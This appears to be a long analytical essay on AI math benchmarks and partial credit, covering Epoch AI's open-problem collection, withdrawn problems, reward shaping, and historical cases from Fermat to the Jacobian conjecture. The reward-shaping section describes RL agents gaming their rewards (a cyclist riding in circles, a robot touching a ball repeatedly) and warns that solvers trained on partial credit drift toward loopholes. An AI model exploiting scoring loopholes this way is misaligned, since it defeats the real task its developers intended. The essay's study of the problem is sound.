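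Their own figures show how much the second item matters. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest disproof of problem 74 cost $47. The official run cost about $10,000 per solved problem, and all their attempts together more than $44,000. An announcement could accurately quote any of these figures.

Nobody has much reason to publish failures. Tao (2026) made this point in a January post praising Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for documenting both good and bad outcomes. From their records, he estimated the success rate on Erdős problems at one or two per cent, a figure that is now out of date. With over 600 problems open, that rate still meant six to twelve solutions, mostly to easy problems, so there could be a steady stream of announcements even though very few attempts succeeded.

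The best remedy for selective reporting is using a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget, and publishing every result. Epoch AI describes its collection of open problems as something of a "denominator" for AI achievements, but its own practice is mixed. It stopped displaying failed attempts on its website in June 2026, although readers can partly reconstruct them because it makes four attempts per problem with each model it tests. Companies that buy the verifiers must report any success to Epoch AI and the problem's contributor, but the Epoch AI post that sets out this condition doesn't mention a duty to report failures.

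### Epoch AI's withdrawals and its advance caveats

The post that launched the pilot called the collection "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". It also listed reasons why a future AI solution might mean less than it seemed to, so that nobody could accuse Epoch AI of inventing excuses later. The table lists these caveats alongside the later record of changes.

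| Advance caveat | What might happen | What the record of changes shows |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Humans supply the main ideas | In August 2026 Epoch AI credited the M23 solution to humans, after an author said no sharp line separated human and AI reasoning |
| Prior work | An overlooked result already does most of the work | No withdrawal on this ground |
| Computing power | A huge conventional search needs less insight than expected | No withdrawal on this ground |
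| Faulty verifier | It accepts an answer without the intended achievement behind it | Two problems withdrawn in July 2026, for a different fault: the verifiers could not detect correct solutions reliably enough |
| Biased sample | AI may be unusually good at problems that a program can check | Affects the whole collection |

One of the two problems with unreliable verifiers was the knot problem that Epoch AI had used as its example of a breakthrough. By mid-September, Epoch AI had also withdrawn a problem about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients (numbers from algebra), because it was no longer confident enough that there was a counterexample small enough to check. In both cases the danger was that a good solver would get no credit, so the withdrawals do not show anyone earning credit unfairly.

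The other two withdrawals match none of the caveats, which covered easy ways a system might solve a good problem but not the possibility that the problem itself was not good enough. On 5 March Epoch AI removed a problem because no solution to it would have been publishable in its own right. The problem's page describes an AI-generated solution. On 31 July it removed the hypergraph problem as too minor.

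The hypergraph problem failed Epoch AI's ten-year condition, which suggests that removing it was a correction rather than a moved goalpost. But the reassessment came only after several models had solved the problem, and Will Brian, who contributed it, had called the AI's work "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". If evaluators mainly re-examine solved problems, they will keep finding reasons to discount them, because doubts about unsolved problems are less urgent. The fair procedure is to apply a new standard to solved and unsolved problems on the same day and leave the old rating visible with its date.

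Whether it made sense to withdraw the hypergraph problem also depends on what the collection is for. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking each failed the problem in all four attempts, while three newer models solved it at least once. Solving it may have been too minor to count as an advance in mathematics, but the problem separated older systems from newer ones.

### The cyclist who rode in circles

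Loopholes matter more when developers use partial credit to train a system, because training pushes the system towards whatever earns points. Jiang and colleagues summarise a warning by Tao that optimising achievements that are easy to benchmark may make mathematical goals diverge from one another.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adopts the strategy that earns the most. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. A beginner almost never reaches the goal, so a reward for arriving teaches it little. They therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, they report in a passage quoted in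 University of Toronto lecture slides. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same fault in a robot footballer, which is rewarded for reaching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly without shooting.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a step from state s to state s′, the learner receives a bonus of

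γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus leaves the best strategies unchanged.

Take γ = 1 and let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Suppose the cyclist rides a loop through four points, A, B, C and D.

| Step | Distance to goal | Reward for approaching only | Bonus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
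|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 100 m to 80 m | 20 | 20 |
| B to C | 80 m to 60 m | 20 | 20 |
| C to D | 60 m to 80 m | 0 | −20 |
| D to A | 80 m to 100 m | 0 | −20 |
| Whole lap | Back at 100 m | 40 | 0 |

Under the first rule, each lap earns 40 points. If reaching the goal is worth 200, a straight ride from A earns 100 + 200 = 300, but eight laps earn 320 without reaching the goal. Under the second rule, a lap earns nothing because each potential is added once and subtracted once. Every route from A to the goal earns a total bonus of exactly 100, so the bonus gives no reason to prefer one route to another.

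*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps in a loop can still earn points when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a cyclist who stands still at A gets 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10 points at every step. After discounting, these add up to 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which approaches 100. A cyclist who rides from A through B and C to the goal gets bonuses of 28, 26 and 60, which after discounting total 28 + 23.4 + 48.6 = 100. Standing still therefore has no advantage, even though it earns points at every step.

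The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) gives in its original wording: for any bonus that does not have this form, there is some task in which no strategy that is best with the bonus is best without it. Other bonuses do not always do harm, but a designer who uses one needs a separate argument that it is safe.

For attempts at a proof, the bonuses have to account for endings as well as loops. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that after T steps the bonuses change the total reward by γ^T times the final potential, minus the initial potential. The final-potential term vanishes if the task goes on forever and γ is below 1. But an attempt at a proof stops when the budget runs out, so the designer has to set the potential to zero at every ending, successful or not.

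Suppose the potential is the number of lemmas proved, a full solution is worth 10, and γ = 1. A cautious solver always proves four easy lemmas and stops. A bold one has a 10% chance of proving all five lemmas, which completes the solution, and otherwise proves nothing. If solvers keep their lemma points, the cautious one earns 4 and the bold one averages 0.1 × (10 + 5) = 1.5, so training favours caution. If the potential drops to zero at the end, the cautious solver loses its four points and ends with 0, while the bold one averages 1. A bonus that satisfies the theorem therefore provides earlier feedback during an attempt but no lasting partial credit.

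Even this bonus is only as helpful as its potential. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from distances and subgoals. The distance is easy to measure for a cyclist, but nobody knows how far away the solution to an open problem is. A potential based on the number of proved lemmas would lead a learner to pursue the Goldbach plan, where four fifths of the lemmas are trivial. The best strategy would stay the same, but the learner might take far longer to find it, or never find it.

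The theorem also doesn't help someone interpret a finished score. It compares strategies by their total reward during training, and it applies to any potential, including a meaningless one. A published result of "four lemmas out of five" is just the potential at the end of an attempt, which may not indicate how close the attempt came to a solution.

### What the remedies cost

Milestones fixed in advance can reward work in the wrong direction. Problem 74 concerns infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, meaning that for any n vertices, the graph on those vertices can be coloured with two colours after deleting at most f(n) edges. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. A designer who followed them would have given credit for examples in which f grew more and more slowly. Astra proved that three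 colours always suffice when f grows slowly enough. Its disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture also took an unexpected route, through a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink to zero. A solver who had seen how such matrices lead to dense sets, but had not managed to build them, would have earned no credit under milestones that rewarded only better bounds.

A designer can keep an open category for unexpected results and ask experts to judge them. This brings back the disagreements of expert grading but keeps them out of the main score.

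A cap on finite cases has a similar drawback. The Hadamard matrix of size 668 was only one finite case, but mathematicians had long recognised 668 as the smallest size for which no such matrix was known. A rule meant to stop solvers from earning credit by checking a billion routine cases should not treat that matrix as another routine case. The designer could solve this by naming a few hard cases in advance and exempting them from the cap, provided the designer knows which cases are hard.

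A private verifier makes it harder to fit a program to the tests, but it also makes it harder for outside researchers to check their solutions. Epoch AI charges for access to its verifiers to help cover the cost of new problems, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. Researchers who can't afford access have to email a solution and wait for Epoch AI to run the check, and they can't easily look for faults in the verifier.

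Strict rules about novelty probably exclude more useful work than any other rules. *LeanMarathon* reports that its system formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. The mathematics was already known, so a scheme that credits only new results would give this work zero. But the Lean proof of the unit distance result grew to 1.2 million lines because groundwork of this kind was missing, and a solver who supplies it makes later proofs easier for everyone. A rule against borrowed techniques would be even worse because, as Epoch AI notes in its caveat about prior work, much of mathematics consists of adapting known results in new ways. It makes more sense to record reused results under their own heading, with the source named, than to score them as failures.

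## Whether partial results came before full proofs in the history of mathematics

Even a score that is hard to cheat is useless as a warning if the results it rewards do not lead to full solutions. The history of mathematics offers evidence on whether they do, because mathematicians proved partial results on many famous problems for decades before anyone settled them. Some final proofs built on those results, while others did not use them. In some cases the partial results supported a conjecture that turned out to be false.

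### Fermat's Last Theorem, one exponent at a time

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any n above 2. A solution for n = 15 would give one for n = 3, since a^15 = (a^5)^3, so it is enough to rule out n = 4 and every odd prime. Fermat proved the case n = 4, Leonhard Euler dealt with n = 3 in the eighteenth century, and others had settled n = 5 and n = 7 by 1839.

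Ernst Kummer then proved Fermat's claim for a whole class of primes at once, now called the regular primes. Adding the p-th roots of 1 to the whole numbers gives a larger number system, which may not have unique factorisation into primes. A whole number called the class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails in that system. A prime p is regular if it does not divide the class number of its system. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67.

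By 1993 Joe Buhler and three colleagues had used computers to extend this approach to every prime exponent up to four million. In 1985 Andrew Granville and Roger Heath-Brown had independently proved the theorem for "almost all" exponents, meaning that the share of exponents up to N that could be exceptions falls to zero as N grows. Credit based on the share of exponents covered would therefore have reached 100% ten years before the full proof.

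The proof took another route. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution a^p + b^p = c^p would give rise to a very odd elliptic curve,

y² = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p).

Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that Frey's curve, which is built from a supposed solution to Fermat's equation, could not be modular, meaning tied to a certain kind of highly symmetric function. Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had earlier conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. If they were right, neither Frey's curve nor the solution could exist. Andrew Wiles proved enough of their conjecture to rule out such a solution in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995), after Richard Taylor had helped him close a gap in the proof.

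Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed the two oldest special cases, Fermat's for exponent 4 and Euler's for exponent 3, because the argument through Frey's curve works only for primes from 5 up. It did not need the later checks of exponents up to four million. The methods behind Kummer's theorem grew into the algebraic number theory that Wiles used.

The most important milestone towards Fermat's Last Theorem was Ribet's reduction of it to the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, just as Gotsman and Linial's reduction was the most important for the sensitivity conjecture. A judge in 1986 would probably not have recognised the importance of Ribet's result. Ribet later recalled that he, like most mathematicians, had thought the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture completely inaccessible. First Proof's referees rejected ProofCouncil's reduction of Guth's problem because of a similar doubt, so by their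 standard Ribet's theorem might have earned no credit.

### The Poincaré conjecture in other dimensions and in three

Any loop on the surface of a ball can shrink to a point without leaving the surface, but a loop that goes through the hole of a doughnut cannot. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a finite three-dimensional space with no edge, in which every loop can shrink to a point, must be the 3-sphere, the three-dimensional counterpart of the ball's surface.

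The Poincaré conjecture, originally about three dimensions, has a version in every dimension. Stephen Smale proved it for five and above around 1960, and Michael Freedman proved it for four in 1982, which left only the original case. Smale's argument requires sliding two-dimensional discs off one another, and three dimensions do not have enough room for that.

Richard Hamilton worked in three dimensions and added a hypothesis. In *Three-manifolds with positive Ricci curvature* (1982), he introduced the Ricci flow, which changes the distances within a space over time according to

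∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g),

where g records the distances and Ric(g) is a kind of average curvature. The flow evens out bumps much as heat spreads through metal. A perfectly round 3-sphere of radius r stays round and shrinks, with r² falling by 4 per unit of time, so it vanishes at time r²/4. Hamilton proved that any finite space with positive Ricci curvature everywhere becomes rounder and rounder. If every loop in it can shrink, it must be a 3-sphere.

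Without that hypothesis, the flow may pinch a thin neck until the curvature there becomes infinite. Hamilton planned to stop the flow just before that happened, cut out the neck, cap the two ends and start again. But he could not rule out one problematic shape, the "cigar", that might form as the space pinched. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman found a quantity that never decreases along the flow, used it to rule out the cigar, and carried out the surgery. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its prize in 2010, and he declined it.

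Freedman's and Hamilton's papers appeared in the same volume of the *Journal of Differential Geometry*. A judge in 1982 could reasonably have rated Freedman's higher because it settled the Poincaré conjecture in dimension four, and it later brought him a Fields Medal. But it did not help with dimension three, while Hamilton's restricted case became the start of the proof there. His method, the Ricci flow, can run in any three-dimensional space, although he could follow it to the end only in some of them. Smale's method could not start in dimension three. A judge who asked whether a method still applied without the restriction could have distinguished the two results in 1982, but could not have known that the flow would succeed.

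### Circuits without NOT gates

Hamilton's obstacle took twenty years to overcome. For some other problems, mathematicians have proved that a whole family of methods cannot work. Such a proof is called a barrier result. The best-known examples concern P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

One way to prove that P and NP are different is to study the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. It would be enough to show that the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit that solves this problem must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of points.

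In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved this kind of growth for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana strengthened his bound to an exponential in 1987. Adding links to a network never destroys a clique, so a circuit can solve the problem without NOT gates. This encouraged the hope that allowing NOT gates would not make the circuits much smaller.

In 1985 Razborov proved that monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, also need more than polynomially many gates to decide whether all the points in a network can be paired off along its links. Computers solve that problem quickly, so a problem can be hard without NOT gates and easy with them. The clique bound therefore does not carry over to ordinary circuits.

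Razborov and Steven Rudich then looked at the methods people had used for circuits that do have NOT gates. In *Natural Proofs*, which they first presented in 1994, they observed that the known arguments all rely on a property of functions with three features:

- No function that a small circuit can compute has the property.
- A fair share of random functions have it.
- A computer can test for it quickly, given the function's full table of values.

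Such a test would distinguish random functions from those that small circuits compute. But much of modern cryptography assumes that some small circuits compute functions that no feasible test can distinguish from random ones. If sufficiently strong cryptography of this kind exists, no "natural" proof can show that a problem needs more than polynomially many gates. The barrier depends on that assumption and does not rule out other kinds of proof.

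Someone designing milestones for P versus NP in 1984 who listed "a bound for monotone circuits" as the halfway point would have had to reconsider within a year. Razborov's clique theorem was still true and important, but it had become weaker evidence that a solution was close.

### Prime gaps from 70 million to 240

The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If H is the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often, the conjecture is that H = 2. Nobody had proved that H is finite until 2013, when Yitang Zhang showed that it is at most 70,000,000. James Maynard then lowered this bound to 600, and the online collaboration Polymath lowered it to 246. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, August 2026) proved a bound of 240. According to *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026), a concurrent preprint reports the same bound,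 and several others claim improvements.

A scheme that gave credit for the distance covered between 70,000,000 and 2 would award 99.9997% of the total for the bound of 246. This figure is misleading because of the method used to prove the bound.

1. Choose a pattern of k whole numbers, such as 0, 2 and 6, and slide it along the number line. Some patterns are useless. With 0, 2 and 4, for example, one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3.
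2. Give each position n a weight, so that positions likely to contain many primes count for more.
3. If the weighted average number of primes in the pattern is above 1, some positions must contain at least two primes. Their gap is no longer than the pattern.

In Maynard's version, the third step works whenever a quantity M_k, which depends only on k, exceeds 4. The table combines Polymath's lower bounds for M_k, as Lewulis lists them, with the length of the shortest usable pattern.

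| Numbers in the pattern (k) | Shortest usable pattern | Lower bound for M_k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.646 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.007 |
| 10 | 32 | 2.545 |
| 54 | 270 | 4.002 |

So 54 numbers are enough. Polymath reduced this to 50 with a refinement, and the shortest pattern of 50 numbers has length 246. Stadlmann combined this refinement with newer results on how primes are distributed in arithmetic progressions and needed only 49. This is the smallest possible improvement on 246, and she expects more computing power to produce a better one.

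Twin primes, however, need k = 2, and Polymath proved that M_k is at most (k/(k − 1)) · log k. For k = 2 this bound is 1.386, so no choice of weights can reach the threshold of 4. Assuming an unproved hypothesis about how evenly the primes are spread lowers the threshold to 2, which M_5 just exceeds. Polymath proved H ≤ 6 by assuming a stronger form of the hypothesis and making further refinements.

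Polymath also showed that purely sieve-based arguments like these cannot get below 6 because of the parity problem. A sieve cannot reliably distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number, so it has trouble separating a prime from a product of two primes. There may still be a long series of better bounds between 240 and 6, but the last step to 2 requires some other kind of information.

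### The share of zeros on the critical line

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many of them do, and later mathematicians proved lower bounds on the proportion that do. *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) and *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) trace the record for this proportion up to 2020.

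| Year | Proven share on the line | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Some positive share | Selberg |
| 1974 | More than 1/3 | Levinson |
| 1989 | More than 2/5 | Conrey |
| 2011 | More than 41% | Bui, Conrey and Young |
| 2020 | More than 5/12 (41.7%) | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler; independently Wu |
| August 2026 | More than 67.25% | Alpöge and Furman, using Claude |

The record rose by less than two percentage points between 1989 and 2020, and then *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026) raised it by more than 25. Youness Lamzouri soon gave a second proof in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026). The slow progress up to 2020 might have suggested that the known methods were nearly exhausted.

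According to *Proportions of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), even the new constant, 0.6725, dates from the 1970s, when Hugh Montgomery and a colleague named Taylor obtained it as a bound on the share of zeros that are simple (not repeated). Their work assumed the Riemann hypothesis, while the theorem of August 2026 does not. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) asks whether mathematicians could have proved the two-thirds bound 26 years earlier by combining two existing papers, and builds another proof on those papers' methods. If they could have, the long plateau was due to where mathematicians were looking rather than to a mathematical barrier.

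The record has risen only slightly since. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) reaches 67.35%. It also cites an August preprint that claims 79.62%, but that claim has apparently not been accepted, since papers from October still present much smaller gains as new.

Even showing that 100% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line would not have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Up to height T, the function has roughly (T/2π) · log T zeros. If about √T of them were off the line, the share on the line would still approach 100% as T grew. The theorem of Granville and Heath-Brown similarly did not rule out exceptions to Fermat's claim.

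Three months after the jump to two thirds, Alpöge released the Lean proof of the hypothesis itself. Going by the dates alone, a forecaster who took the jump as a warning that a full proof was coming would have been right. But Alpöge had used Claude for both results, so the jump may have been a sign that the solvers had become much stronger, whether or not this problem had come closer to a solution.

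### A counterexample in three dimensions

The results on primes and zeros supported statements that most people still believe, but decades of correct partial results also supported the Jacobian conjecture, which is false.

A polynomial map in three dimensions sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never folds or crushes space around any point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every such map can be reversed by another polynomial map. The conjecture that it can, in any number of dimensions, was on Smale's 1998 list of 18 major problems for the new century.

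*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) lists the partial results proved before 2026. Wang had proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most 2, in any number of variables. Moh had verified it in two variables up to degree 100. Bass, Connell and Wright, and separately Yagzhev, had shown that it would be enough to prove the conjecture for maps that add only cubic terms to x.

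On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points land on (−1/4, 0, 0). One is (0, 0, −1/4), where every term except the z in f₁ vanishes. Another is (1, −3/2, 13/2). There 1 + xy is −1/2, so

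- f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The third point is (−1, 3/2, 13/2). This map has no inverse because it sends three different points to the same point.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is not in serious doubt. Others had verified it by the next morning, according to Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it in Isabelle, a different proof assistant from Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They also proved that it gives a counterexample in every higher dimension if you add coordinates and leave them unchanged. Van den Essen, who wrote a book on the conjecture in 2000, has since described a simpler way to find a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the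 Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The two-dimensional case was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

The older theorems are all still true. Moh's theorem goes up to degree 100 but covers only two variables, so it doesn't conflict with Alpöge's three polynomials, which have degrees 7, 6 and 4. Because a proof for cubic maps would have proved the whole conjecture, the conjecture must also fail for some cubic map, perhaps in many more variables, and attempts to complete the proof that way could not have succeeded.

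One earlier result did suggest, correctly, that the conjecture was false. Sergey Pinchuk had constructed a polynomial map of the ordinary plane that sends different points to the same place although its determinant is never zero. The determinant varies from point to point, so the map did not refute the conjecture, but Gao calls it an early warning. A scheme that rewarded only steps towards a proof would have given it no credit.

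### Unit distances and the pull of a true theorem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, and this exponent tends to 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the best possible exponent also tends to 1. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984 that this exponent cannot exceed 4/3.

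Nobody improved significantly on the grid for almost 80 years. Mathematicians had another reason for confidence, according to OpenAI (2026). They had proved that the conjecture holds for "most" other ways of measuring distance in the plane, though ordinary distance turned out to be an exception.

Proving a weaker result can also mislead people about the full conjecture. The unit distance conjecture says that among n points, no single distance can occur much more than n times. If that is true, the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points must produce nearly n different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved this weaker statement, which can hold even if the conjecture is false. In a reflection included in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Timothy Gowers recalls that he took their success as a sign that someone would eventually prove the conjecture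 too, and that it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample.

OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May 2026. Its model treated the square grid as a set of complex numbers with whole-number parts, then replaced these with numbers from more complicated systems of increasingly high degree. This gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. Will Sawin then showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014.

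The best exponent was known to lie between 1 and 4/3, and is now known to lie between 1.014 and 4/3. This result fully resolved Erdős's conjecture, though the true exponent is still unknown. A scheme that scored progress by the remaining gap would have given it little credit, because the gap shrank by only about 4%.

The disproof is well confirmed. Nine mathematicians, including Alon, checked and simplified it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the main theorem that assumes two older theorems and has 14,831 lines, compared with 1.2 million for the full version. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* needs no extra assumptions but proves a weaker result. It shows that the number of unit-distance pairs can exceed n^(1 + C/log log n) for every constant C. This contradicts the literal wording of the 1946 conjecture but does not give a bound of n^(1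 + δ) for a fixed δ > 0.

Bloom suspects that most of the human effort had gone into proving the conjecture. To find the counterexample, he writes, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to refute the conjecture, even though Erdős had said he believed it. They would also have had to believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough about them to succeed.

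Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it, with extra weight for surprising hints. This measure helps explain how progress can mislead. "Look for a counterexample" is a very short hint, but it would have been very useful to someone who was sure that the conjecture was true. By this measure, Guth and Katz's theorem arguably made the problem harder for Gowers, because it made him more confident of the wrong answer.

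### Hilbert's ranking and Gasarch's polls

Experts judging a partial result can consider much more than a scoring rule includes, such as how promising a method feels, but their record as forecasters is poor. According to Constance Reid's biography *Hilbert* (1970), David Hilbert said in a lecture around 1920 that he expected to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in his lifetime. He thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

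Rodion Kuzmin proved the third of these in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in 1995. If the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, the three problems were solved in the reverse of the order Hilbert predicted, with the Riemann hypothesis last, 83 years after his death.

By 1920 Hilbert knew of substantial partial results on the two problems he thought would fall first, including Hardy's theorem on the Riemann hypothesis and Kummer's on Fermat's Last Theorem. The decisive partial result on the third, the transcendence of 2^√2, came only in 1929, when Alexander Gelfond proved that numbers such as e^π are transcendental. Within a year Kuzmin adapted Gelfond's method to numbers such as 2^√2, and by 1934 Gelfond and Theodor Schneider had independently proved a general theorem that covers both kinds of number. The problem Hilbert considered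 the most remote therefore progressed as designers of partial credit hope, from one special case to a second and then to the full result.

The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers on whether P equals NP. Of the 100 people who answered in 2002, 61 thought P and NP are different, 9 thought they are equal, and the rest gave other answers or no opinion. In the 2019 poll, 88% thought they are different. The respondents were volunteers, and the group changed from one poll to the next.

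Nobody can yet mark these answers right or wrong. Gasarch also asked when the problem would be solved. Fewer than a fifth of the 2002 respondents expected a solution before 2020, and those who did were wrong. The growing majority may be right about the answer itself, but their view rests partly on the fact that nobody has found a fast algorithm in decades. The unit distance conjecture had similar support because nobody had beaten the grid for decades.

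Experts can also be surprised by how soon a result they consider possible arrives. On 16 April 2026 Bloom put the unit distance problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems. He believed that AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of them, but writes that he did not expect this to happen only a month later.

### How long conjectures wait

A larger sample might give better forecasts than individual judgement. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette studied the time between a conjecture's formulation and its proof. They could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has the same 1% chance of being proved each year and the average wait is 100 years. Under this model, the chance of a proof in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, whether the conjecture was posed last week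 or 300 years ago.

Hisano and Sornette doubt that their data can support any firm conclusion. Their list of conjectures was incomplete, and the large growth in the number of mathematicians over the period hides the underlying pattern.

The study recorded when people posed and proved each conjecture, but not the partial results in between, so it did not test whether milestones make a difference. A constant rate, taken literally, would mean that they don't. A test would compare the yearly rate of solutions before and after a particular kind of milestone. If the rate rose from 1% to 3% once someone had proved a restricted case, that kind of case would help predict full solutions.

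Famous cases cannot replace such a test, because people choose them knowing the outcome. Suppose that mathematicians find partial results for 900 of 1,000 open problems. Over the next century, they solve 90 of those 900 problems and 10 of the other 100. A historian who studied only the solved problems would find that partial results came before 90% of the solutions, even though mathematicians solved a tenth of the problems in each group.

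How often partial results came before full proofs is unknown, but nearly all prominent problems gather partial results. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the three famous Erdős problems that AI systems solved before their test had all been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. Most of the 68 conjectures they selected had also received much attention, and the systems they tested failed on nearly all of them.

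Whether a result counts as a step toward a proof depends on how the problem was eventually solved. Hamilton's theorem counts as a step toward the Poincaré conjecture because Perelman finished what Hamilton had started, though nobody in 1982 could have known that the eventual proof would use the Ricci flow. If someone had found a proof that avoided it, historians would probably group Hamilton's theorem with Kummer's, as fine mathematics that the final proof bypassed.

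## Whether milestones predict full solutions by AI systems

Lists of open problems that someone fixed in advance avoid the bias of famous cases, and AI benchmarks now provide several. On such a list, a milestone has predictive validity if

P(solved later | passed) > P(solved later | failed).

For a milestone to predict full solutions, solvers must later settle a larger share of the problems where a system passed the milestone than of the problems where it failed.

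The size of the difference matters too. Suppose AI systems will solve 50 of 1,000 open problems within a year, and today's best system passes some milestone on 45 of those 50. How well a pass predicts a full solution then depends on how often the system also passes on the other 950.

| Passes among the 950 | Chance of a solution after a pass | Chance of a solution after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 570 (60%) | 45 of 615, or 7.3% | 5 of 385, or 1.3% |
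| 95 (10%) | 45 of 140, or 32.1% | 5 of 860, or 0.6% |

Both milestones meet the definition, but a pass on the easier one only raises a forecaster's estimate of a full solution from 5% to about 7%. A fail is more informative because it cuts the estimate to about a quarter of its starting value. Easy milestones are therefore better for identifying problems that AI systems are unlikely to solve than problems they are about to solve.

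A milestone can also seem to predict full solutions only because some systems are better at everything. Suppose two systems each try a milestone on 100 problems and then spend longer on the full problems.

| | Solved after passing the milestone | Solved after failing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Strong system | 20 of 80 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Both together | 21 of 100 (21%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |

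In the combined row, passing the milestone more than doubles the chance of a solution, but within each system it makes no difference. A fair test therefore compares passed and failed problems for the same system. A milestone isn't needed to show that one system is stronger than another, because any general test could do that. Differences between problems are less of a worry for forecasting, because a milestone that works by picking out the easier problems is still useful.

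### Warm-ups and the first solved problem

In Epoch AI's first tests, in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think generally passed the warm-ups but failed the open problems. They sometimes tried numerical optimisation on open problems that probably needed a conceptual approach, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

If a system passes nearly every warm-up, the passes don't help identify which problems it is closest to solving. The hypergraph problem was an exception, because GPT-5.2 Pro failed its warm-up as well as the single challenge and the full problem. Ranking the problems by their warm-up results in January would have put this one near the bottom. But by March GPT-5.4 Pro had solved the full problem, the first in the collection that Epoch AI announced as solved by AI.

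In Epoch AI's repeat runs of the full problem, three newer models succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts and three older models in none of 12. If all 24 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that all five successes would come from the newer models would be less than 2%.

The difference between January and March was therefore mostly in the models' ability. GPT-5.2 Pro's failure on the warm-up fairly reflected its ability, but a stronger model replaced it within months. The published results for the newer models cover only the full problem, so they don't show whether those models would have passed the warm-up.

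### A verifier's verdict as a milestone

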